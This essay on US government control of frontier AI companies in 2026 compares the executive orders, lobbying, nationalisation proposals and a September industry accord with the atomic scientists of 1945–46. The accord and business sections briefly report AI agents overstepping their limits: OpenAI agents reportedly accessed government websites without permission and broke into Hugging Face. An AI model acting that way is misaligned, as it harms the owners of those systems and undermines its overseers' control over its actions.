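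Conner (2026) calls the result a de facto licensing system in *The Many Open Questions*, an essay for the national security law site Lawfare. The president's June order on AI explicitly ruled out mandatory licensing and set up a voluntary framework for reviewing new models. But a company that has seen the government shut down a rival's model will want to know whether its own is acceptable, and it can only find out by asking. The government reportedly finished the framework in August without publishing it. Conner points out that outsiders therefore don't know which models it covers or whether a developer may also share them with foreign governments.

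People with different politics share this view. The Center for American Progress's *The Trump Administration Has Created a De Facto Licensing System* (2026), from a liberal think tank, calls the framework voluntary "in name only". The Foundation for American Innovation's *What Should Be Done* (2026), from a group much closer to the administration, had reached a similar conclusion by 26 June. However, a Just Security essay argued that the courts would quickly stop a mandatory system that had no basis in statute. That is probably true, but a court can act only if somebody sues, and OpenAI did not want to.

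An ordinary licence might suit developers better, because applicants can usually read the standard, expect an answer by a certain date and appeal against a refusal. OpenAI had none of these assurances when it held back GPT-5.6.

Amodei had asked for something like an ordinary licensing system days before Lutnick's letter arrived. In an essay that June quoted by Rozenshtein, he wrote that the government "should have the power to block or deter deployment" of models that outside assessors found unacceptably risky. He also wanted protection against "political favoritism or arbitrary decisions". After the order, Anthropic repeated that it supported a blocking power if Congress created it and decisions rested on technical facts. Like the physicists who backed a state monopoly in 1946, Amodei was asking the state to take some control away from people like himself. He would have less control over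 releases, but an official who disliked him would find it harder to use the power against Anthropic alone.

### Thompson's nuclear argument

Ben Thompson had argued in March that developers should expect the state to assert control. His essay, Stratechery's *Anthropic and Alignment*, was about Anthropic's refusal to drop its limits on military use. His argument runs roughly as follows:

1. Laws are worth only as much as somebody's ability to enforce them, so in a serious conflict the side with more force decides.
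2. A few capabilities, such as nuclear weapons, are powerful enough to limit what even the United States can do.
3. AI is on the way to becoming one of them. Thompson relies here on Amodei, who had compared selling advanced chips to China to selling nuclear weapons to North Korea.
4. A private firm that controls such a capability and sets its own terms is building a power base that could rival the armed forces.
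5. The US government will not tolerate a rival of that kind, and it has the means to stop one.

Thompson concludes that Anthropic can either accept a subordinate position, leaving decisions about military use to Congress and the president, or expect the government to destroy it or remove Amodei. He does not want Anthropic destroyed. He grants that current models are nowhere near rivalling the US military, so his argument is about where the technology is going.

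Noah Smith, an economics writer and friend of Amodei's, agrees with Thompson in Noahpinion's *If AI is a weapon, why don't we regulate it like one?*. Smith argues that a state has to keep a monopoly on force to function at all, which is why Americans may own guns but not working tanks or nuclear bombs. If frontier AI becomes as powerful as its makers expect, letting a company keep full control of it would be like letting the company own nuclear weapons.

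### Replies to Thompson

Wiblin (2026), a podcast host who has long called for more government oversight of AI, accepts much of this as a prediction of how powerful governments behave. But he objects that Thompson goes from predicting that the government would do this to saying that people should accept it. Thompson does seem to make both claims, since he ends by telling Anthropic to align itself with reality.

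The prediction depends on how far the law restrains the government. Thompson's first premise comes from international relations, where no court can give orders to the United States. American courts can, and Judge Lin's ruling protected most of Anthropic's business from the Pentagon. But the D.C. Circuit upheld the other designation, and in June Anthropic switched off its best models within hours of a legally doubtful order. These cases suggest that the law limits what the executive can do to a firm, but often too late to prevent the initial harm.

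Refusing a contract is also different from dictating policy. Palmer Luckey, who founded the weapons company Anduril, argues that even an innocent-looking term, such as a ban on targeting civilians, leaves a supplier to judge who is a civilian. Wiblin agrees that this is a fair reason for the Pentagon to choose another supplier, but not to punish the one that refused. The policy writer Dean Ball, whom Smith quotes, similarly thinks that the armed forces probably should not accept such terms, but that a government which threatens to ruin a company for refusing to do business its way no longer respects private property.

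Anthropic could hardly have dictated policy in February, because the Pentagon had other suppliers. It would have come much closer if Claude had been the only model good enough for the job, but the government would then also have had the most to gain from taking the model by force. Coercion gives the state another alternative to a deal, which limits how much leverage a firm can gain. A developer that is slightly better than its rivals can ask for slightly better terms, but the government may stop negotiating with one that nobody can replace.

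Wiblin doubts that fear of a private superpower explains the Pentagon's behaviour. He wrote in March that a government with that fear would deal with the whole industry and propose legislation, whereas this one punished a single company over a contract. His objection weakened in June, when the government restrained OpenAI too, although by a polite request, and officials told Axios that any model at Mythos's level would have to go through the administration. But the government still had not asked Congress for a licensing law. The technology blogger Gruber (2026) reads Thompson's essay as a case against rule by corporations, but he too complained that Congress was missing from the affair.

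Even a determined state would find AI harder to monopolise than uranium. Graylin and Rosenwasser (2026), in *Will the New Export Controls Shake the Foundations*, argue that a deployed model "is not enriched uranium" that a government can lock away without consequences. Hundreds of millions of people depended on Anthropic's models, and each foreign government that saw them withdrawn had a reason to look for alternatives. The day after the order, China's Z.ai released GLM-5.2 and advertised access without borders. Graylin and Rosenwasser treat the timing as a response to the order. The advertising may have been a response, but Z.ai must have trained the model well before.

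Khawam (2026) observes in *How Export Controls Can—and Cannot—Reduce the Risks of Open-Weight Models* that a developer loses control of its weights once it publishes them, though he thinks export controls can still work at the right points. American law is another obstacle. Thorlin (2026) writes in *The Supreme Court’s Open-Weight AI Regulation Gauntlet* that a series of Supreme Court decisions has left the federal government only a narrow path to regulating open-weight models.

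If capable models are available everywhere, the government cannot keep AI from its enemies by controlling one company. This is a good objection to a state monopoly on AI, but it gives Anthropic much less protection, because the government can still control the company.

### The Defense Production Act

Congress passed the Defense Production Act in 1950, early in the Korean War. It lets the president require companies to accept government orders and fill them before anyone else's. Hegseth threatened in February to use this emergency power against Anthropic's restrictions.

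Under the Act, the company stays with its owners and is paid for its work, so if war planners urgently needed Claude, a compulsory order would be less destructive than a blacklist. But the Act is better suited to making a factory deliver its usual goods sooner than to changing the terms on which it sells them. Under the regulations, a supplier may normally reject an order if the buyer won't meet its regular terms of sale. Anthropic could argue that its two bans are such terms, and the Pentagon could answer that Anthropic had already relaxed other rules for national security customers. An order to retrain Claude to stop refusing certain tasks would be harder to defend, since Anthropic would have to make something it had never sold.

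The journalist Spencer Ackerman goes much further in *No Bailouts, Just Confiscations* (2026), calling for the government to seize the AI companies under the Defense Production Act and pay their owners nothing. He regards AI as a weapon of mass destruction held by a few untrustworthy men, so he sees its ownership as a question of who governs the country.

The current Defense Production Act probably would not let the government take control of private AI systems. Congress let the Act's original powers to requisition and condemn property lapse in 1953, and the Fifth Amendment requires the government to pay for property it takes. The nearest precedent also weighs against a seizure. In 1952, facing a strike during the Korean War, Truman ordered his commerce secretary to seize most of the country's steel mills. The Supreme Court ruled within two months that he had no authority to do so, and the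 owners got their mills back. Truman needed a law from Congress to keep the mills, although he had not needed one to overrule the physicists on the General Advisory Committee.

### Shares and nationalisation

Congress could pass a law to take control of private AI systems, as it did for atomic energy in 1946. Owners put up little resistance then because the government had already built and paid for nearly all the plants that made bomb material. But investors valued Anthropic at $965 billion in May 2026, so buying half of it would have cost about $480 billion, and the government would still have had to take control of OpenAI, Google and the others.

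Senator Bernie Sanders has proposed that the public own 50% of the large AI companies through a sovereign wealth fund. R Street Institute's *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026) cites reports that senior Trump administration officials held preliminary talks with companies including OpenAI and Anthropic about a milder option, in which the government would take shares or part of their profits.

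Public ownership of shares in AI companies would spread the gains from AI more widely, which matters if AI replaces many people's work, but it might do little for public control. A government that held ordinary shares in Anthropic would receive money but couldn't set the company's policy, because the founders have voting control. Ownership could also weaken regulation, because a treasury that expects income from a new model has a reason to hope that the government's safety testers don't delay it.

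Full nationalisation would give the government control as well as money. Supporters can argue that elected officials would then answer for decisions that a few chief executives now make in private, and that a single owner could slow development without worrying about domestic rivals. Alex Karp, the head of Palantir, has warned that nationalisation will happen if Silicon Valley takes away office jobs while refusing to help the armed forces.

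R Street's Adam Thierer argues that state ownership would replace competition, in which firms discover what works, with officials' guesses about which companies and designs deserve support. He prefers to address AI's harms with broad taxes and general rules. The Manhattan Project managed well enough under state ownership, but it had one well-defined product and no customers. A nationalised Anthropic would have to keep serving banks and programmers while the government decided its purpose. State ownership also doesn't guarantee caution, as the decision to build the hydrogen bomb showed.

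The founders would lose the most in a nationalisation, since their votes would no longer give them any control. Their employees would be in much the same position as the staff of Los Alamos, where the state owned the work but could not make anyone stay. According to Graylin and Rosenwasser, as much as 70% of the technical staff at some leading developers is foreign-born. Many of these people could not get a security clearance, and others might refuse to work for the government. Employees could again threaten to resign, as Bacher did in 1943, but the threat would be weaker if the government had seized models that could do most of the research without them.

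## Do money and lobbying give firms influence the physicists lacked?

Only Congress could nationalise the AI companies, and those companies spend millions of dollars a year on lobbying in Washington. The atomic scientists also wanted something from Congress in 1945, but they had hardly any money.

### The scientists' resources

According to Briggle's encyclopedia entry *Federation of American Scientists*, the postwar scientists' movement had roughly 3,000 people, and about 90% of the Manhattan Project's scientists supported the Federation's aims. The Federation's own count is nearly 2,500 members by 1948. In 1969, when it was at its weakest, it had a budget of about $7,000 (around $60,000 in today's money) and a mostly volunteer staff. It was more active in 1946, but it had only one secretary, so it can't have been spending much then either.

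The scientists relied on other groups to reach the public. The National Committee on Atomic Information, which began work in 1945, provided press material, radio programmes and speakers to explain atomic energy in plain language. Its cooperating organisations included the American Federation of Labor and the Federal Council of the Churches of Christ, according to the Library of Congress, which holds the committee's records. Albert Einstein and Szilard founded a committee to raise private donations only in May 1946, weeks before the Senate passed the McMahon bill.

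Prestige gave the Manhattan Project scientists much of the influence that money gives a company. In March 1946 Thorfin Hogness, a Chicago chemist, went to Washington to oppose an amendment that would have given the armed forces a large role in the new atomic commission. He soon got a meeting with General Dwight Eisenhower, the Army's chief of staff, who also wanted to limit the military's power. With Eisenhower's support, Hogness persuaded the amendment's sponsor to accept weaker wording.

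But the scientists could not count on public support. When news broke in February 1946 of a Soviet spy ring in Canada, letters to Congress in favour of the McMahon bill slowed to a trickle almost overnight. A company can at least keep paying its lobbyists when public support falls.

### What AI companies spend

The largest AI companies now spend millions of dollars each on federal lobbying.

| Company | Period in 2026 | Federal lobbying |
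|---|---|---|
| Google | January to June | about $6.5 million |
| Microsoft | January to June | about $5 million |
| Anthropic | January to June | $3.53 million |
| OpenAI | January to June | $2.22 million |
| Meta | July to September | $5.9 million |

The half-year figures come from Digi.no's *KI-gigantene pøser ut penger på lobbyvirksomhet* ("AI giants pour out money on lobbying"), which summarises a Financial Times report. Meta's figure comes from Gold (2026), *Meta tops Big Tech lobbying as AI labs talk antitrust*. Anthropic's spending had nearly tripled and OpenAI's had nearly doubled. In the third quarter, Anthropic, OpenAI and the chip company Nvidia together spent about $7.5 million, 61% more than a year earlier, according to POGO's *Boom in Major AI Company Spending on Lobbyists*.

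These are small sums for the companies. At its October revenue rate, Anthropic takes in $3.53 million about every 23 minutes, so it could afford to spend far more on lobbying if it thought that would help.

AI developers, executives and investors gave more than $180 million to super PACs and to groups that hide their donors ahead of the 2026 midterm elections, according to Campaign Legal Center's *The AI Industry’s Influence Operation* (2026). Super PACs are committees that can raise and spend unlimited amounts on elections as long as they don't coordinate with the candidates.

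The donors disagree about regulation. Leading the Future, the biggest network, favours light regulation and a single set of national rules that overrides state laws. The venture capitalists Marc Andreessen and Ben Horowitz gave it $25 million each, and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, and his wife are also among its largest donors. Anthropic backs Public First, which wants stronger safeguards. Amodei personally gave $1 million to the Public First network, and Anthropic gave millions to a related nonprofit on condition that it not spend the money on elections, according to Sledge (2026), in *AI Tried to Buy the Midterms*.

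Both supporters and opponents of AI regulation spend heavily on elections. Brendan Steinhauser, who runs a group that campaigns for AI safeguards, exaggerated when he told POGO that "all of the money is on the side of no regulation". In the most expensive contest, a Democratic primary in New York, Leading the Future spent more than $8.1 million against Alex Bores, who co-wrote the state's AI safety law, while Public First spent about $15 million supporting him. Bores lost, but the winner, Micah Lasher, had also campaigned on AI safety, so Leading the Future doesn't seem to have gained an ally.

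The AI super PACs did no better in the general election. Stan (2026) reports in *AI super PACs’ biggest general election bet lost in South Carolina* that they spent $79 million across 68 seats over the whole cycle, and that most Republicans backed by super PACs on either side in the closest races lost. Leading the Future's committees spent $4.8 million backing a Senate candidate in South Carolina, who also lost after her opponent called her "Data Center Darline". Altman had said in October that AI money in politics was clearly not working.

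Election results may understate what the money buys. Leading the Future copied its approach from the cryptocurrency industry, which built up a large fund and used it to punish politicians who favoured regulation. If the threat of such spending deters a legislator from introducing a bill, people outside the office may never know. But Sledge found, shortly before the election, that only 5% of the AI groups' direct spending had gone to contested general election races. A candidate in a safe seat will probably take a donor's calls but doesn't need the donor's money to win, which suggests that much of the general election spending bought access but little leverage.

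### The order Trump would not sign

The fate of one federal policy gives a better idea of what AI companies can get from the government. Anthropic's announcement of Mythos in April 2026 alarmed officials, and by May the White House had drafted an executive order on AI and cybersecurity. Frazier and Rozenshtein (2026) describe a leaked copy in *AI Governance by Phone Call*. Under the draft, a developer could ask the government whether its new model counted as a "covered frontier model", based on a threshold set using classified National Security Agency tests. If it did, the developer could give officials and selected partners access for up to 90 days before release so they could find and fix security holes. Developers were free to decline, and the draft expressly ruled out a licensing requirement.

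Trump invited company leaders to a signing ceremony for an AI executive order on 21 May, then cancelled it about three hours before it began, with some of them already on their way to Washington. He told reporters that he "didn't like certain aspects of it" and did not want to endanger America's lead over China. Sacks, who had stepped down as the White House's AI adviser in March, had called him that morning. Kahn (2026) reports in *Tech billionaires convinced Trump to back off an AI executive order* that Elon Musk and Mark Zuckerberg, whose companies both build advanced models, made similar calls. Anthropic and OpenAI had indicated support for the order.

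The leaked draft and Trump's remarks are good evidence of what he rejected and the reason he gave. The evidence about the calls is weaker because it comes largely from unnamed officials. One of them said that Sacks had "derailed" the order, while another source said that Trump "just hates regulation". If the second source is right, the callers may only have reminded him of what he already thought.

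If the reports are right, three men with access to the president prevailed by phoning him, over two leading developers and officials who had negotiated the text for weeks. Szilard tried to see Truman in May 1945 but got no further than Byrnes. The callers' advantage had little to do with lobbying budgets, because a phone call costs almost nothing.

Public campaigning was less effective than it had been in 1945. That same week, former Trump adviser Steve Bannon and more than 60 other supporters of the president had asked him to require tests of powerful models before release, a much stronger policy than the one he had just refused to sign.

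Sacks reportedly warned Trump that a voluntary review would become a licence in practice. His fear was reasonable, but cancelling the order did not remove the danger. Frazier and Rozenshtein predicted that without a settled process the government would deal with companies through back channels and overreact when a serious threat appeared. The order that shut down Fable came less than three weeks later.

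### A shorter window and an unpublished framework

Trump signed a new version on 2 June without a ceremony. The clearest change was that it cut the voluntary review from 90 days to 30. The Next Web's *Trump quietly signs a downsized AI executive order* overstates the change by describing the review in the rejected draft as mandatory. The leaked text of that draft made participation voluntary.

It is hard to tell who asked for the shorter window. The Next Web attributes it to Silicon Valley's objections to compulsory tests, but the leaked draft contained no such tests. O'Brien (2026), in *Trump killed his own AI order, then quietly signed another one*, reports only that some people in the industry had expected a longer period. Anthropic, OpenAI and Google each welcomed the order. Treasury Secretary Bessent was reportedly among those in the administration who wanted the earlier draft signed,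 so pressure from inside the government may explain why an order was signed at all.

The June order gave officials until August to work out the details. On 4 August they went through a draft framework at the White House with companies including OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Microsoft and Nvidia. The administration did not plan to publish the framework, according to *White House won't publicly release AI model evaluation framework* (Forlini, 2026). Forlini could not establish whether the reason was national security, a wish to avoid outside comment or something else. None of the reports names a company that asked for secrecy.

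Outsiders know the framework's contents only through anonymous sources. Nolan (2026), in *Washington is keeping its AI rulebook private. Smaller AI labs aren’t happy*, reports that it covers closed models with state-of-the-art abilities that present national security risks, but a source said it did not clearly define "state-of-the-art" or "national-security risk". Developers would submit models that were nearly ready for launch. During the review, they would keep the models in high-security environments and limit their own employees' access.

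That last provision would inconvenience the large developers, which use unreleased models in their own research, so they evidently didn't get everything they might have wanted. But they saw and discussed the rules, while smaller companies had to guess what was in them. The framework appears to leave out open-weight models. This could help a company that publishes its weights by sparing it a review, or hurt it if customers come to prefer models that the government has examined. A small company can't easily argue for either outcome without seeing the text.

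The amendment Hogness objected to in 1946 was public, so any newspaper or church group that wanted to help him could read it. The AI companies did not need public support to influence the August framework, which made their influence easier to exercise and much harder for others to check.

### The accord of 29 September

By late September, OpenAI had confirmed that its agents had accessed websites of the Commerce Department and the financial regulator without permission, and an Australian health portal had been broken into in a similar way. On 29 September, Trump met technology executives at the White House and signed a one-page accord with Amodei, Brockman, Musk, Zuckerberg and the heads of Google and Nvidia.

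The companies agreed to adopt internal controls, assign a team to prevent unintended intrusions, hire an external auditor and have a board committee review the findings. Trump called the accord "morally binding". Associated Press' *Trump says top tech firms have signed accord to ‘self-police’ AI development* (2026) noted that the companies had already taken or promised some of these steps. According to the accord's text, it may make sense to turn them into law "over time". No public authority receives the audits or can punish a company that ignores them, as Görgen (2026) points out in *The AI “owners” are in and out of control*. Trump also backed the rapid expansion of data centres, according to The Straits Times' *Trump, AI CEOs sign voluntary safety pact, back data centre expansion* (2026).

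No good public evidence shows who drafted the accord. The companies had similar ideas. Representatives of OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind had been meeting since July to plan a standards body of their own, and Altman reportedly told employees that they would have to create it without the government. But Trump had turned down even a voluntary review in May, so he may not have needed anyone to talk him into self-regulation.

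Görgen, relying on press reports, writes that Amodei dined alone with Trump two days before the signing and took suggestions for a bill on catastrophic risks to the Senate majority leader the next day. No physicist in 1945 had such access at such a convenient moment. But the accord contains nothing like the power to block dangerous models that Amodei had asked for in June. Basu (2026), in *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*, reports that Amodei told reporters the accord was only "a start", while Sacks presented it as proof that the companies were "accepting responsibility".

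### Business and safety

Between May and September, the companies and their allies avoided compulsory testing, public rules and outside enforcement. This protected their business, except during the weeks when the government withheld Anthropic's models. The safety measures that survived let companies keep control over their releases. Trump's dislike of regulation would explain much of this outcome, so it doesn't prove that the companies were powerful. It does suggest that safety measures are much harder to obtain than permission to carry on.

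Anthropic and OpenAI deserve some credit for supporting the May order, since a developer that submitted a model for 90 days would release it later than a competitor that did not. They were willing to accept this modest, optional disadvantage for the sake of safety, but at first they lost the argument. Their loss is a fairly direct test of the seat-at-the-table argument. The builders who wanted more oversight had expertise and had shown officials why the problem was urgent, but other builders and investors also had access to the president, and he listened to them.

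Anthropic's support for regulation is probably also partly good business, because a company with billions of dollars in revenue can afford expensive mandatory testing more easily than a start-up can. This makes lobbying for rules an ambiguous sign of a company's motives. Anthropic's decision to limit the release of Mythos is a clearer sign, because the company gave up possible sales, but it did not need influence over the government to do that.

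A company can also be linked to opposing policy efforts. OpenAI supported the May order while its president, Brockman, was helping to fund a campaign for lighter regulation. He gave the money personally, so OpenAI can say that its own policy is different, but a legislator worried about the next election may not care much about the distinction.

Within OpenAI, business and safety conflicted more directly. Görgen cites a New York Times report that employees warned managers, months before the company's agents broke into Hugging Face, that nobody was adequately monitoring new models during tests. Managers replied that the tests had to move quickly to meet the release schedule. The employees said that Brockman, who signed the September accord for OpenAI, was responsible for day-to-day security decisions. These employees had contributed to the expertise that made the company worth consulting, but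 they were not among those consulted.

### Who believes the builders?

The physicists had no ownership stake in the bomb, but they had other interests. The McMahon bill promised support for research, and they did not want the Army running their laboratories. Still, nobody could plausibly accuse Szilard of campaigning for civilian control to get rich. Opponents questioned the scientists' loyalty instead. Groves blamed irresponsible scientists for leaking secrets, and in July 1946 a congressman tried to stall the bill with allegations of subversion at Oak Ridge.

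AI executives profit from the technology they advise on, so people can question their motives whatever they say. Critics may suspect them of promoting a product when they call a model safe, and of advertising its power or trying to burden smaller competitors when they call it dangerous. In its leaked prospectus, Anthropic set out a path to a valuation above $2 trillion and warned of "catastrophic or existential risks to humanity". A warning that might put off investors would normally be persuasive, but companies also list risks in a prospectus to protect themselves from lawsuits.

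Recent polling suggests that voters don't want to leave the decisions to the companies. In a May 2026 poll of Republican voters by the Future of Life Institute, 79% wanted the government to test AI models for safety before release, and 87% thought it should be able to block models that threaten national security (reported by Kahn). The institute campaigns about AI's dangers, so its choice of questions may have favoured these answers. People can also want inspections without thinking developers are dishonest, just as most want inspectors in restaurants they like. But Republicans are supposed to be the party more suspicious of regulation, so majorities this large would be surprising if they had much confidence in the developers' judgement.

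In November, voters also rejected data centres in 40 of 41 local and state ballot measures, Stan reports. Many were probably thinking of electricity bills rather than anyone's honesty. Either way, being seen as the AI industry's friend is now risky for a politician, which reduces the value of the industry's donations. In the autumn of 1945, by contrast, a congressman could please his voters by listening to the physicists.

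Distrust of the companies makes them less persuasive advocates for safety, but it does not necessarily weaken the case for safety. It may even help people who ask for binding rules, including former employees who gave up their jobs to speak out.

### Revenue, shareholders and rivals

The best reply on the companies' behalf is that money gives them independence. Anthropic could fight the Pentagon in court and keep lobbying the same government for an AI law, which the Federation of American Scientists could never have afforded to do. On this view, profit may damage a developer's credibility, but without revenue the developer would not be in a position where its credibility mattered.

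Private money does make a company independent of the state, but the company also has to satisfy the people who supply that money, and a stock market listing adds to their number. Altman said on 29 September that OpenAI would delay its listing until it could "make confident safety decisions". That implies he expects public investors to make such decisions harder, or at least thinks the claim sounds reasonable. At the time, OpenAI was reportedly looking for at least $30 billion from private investors at a valuation of about $1.4 trillion. Those investors will also want a return, though they may be more patient than public shareholders.

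Although Anthropic's founders have voting control, a falling share price would make it more expensive to raise money for computing power and would reduce the wealth of the employees the company needs to keep. A founder who accepts these losses for the sake of safety can stay in charge, but the company falls behind. Listing does help outsiders learn things that a private developer could have kept quiet, because a public company must disclose important risks and investors can sue it if it misleads them.

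Rivals probably limit a company's independence more than shareholders do, since customers can leave a developer that delays a model for extra testing. This gives a safety-minded company a reason to spend its political money on rules that bind every developer. Such rules would let it slow down without losing its market position, which the September accord does not do.
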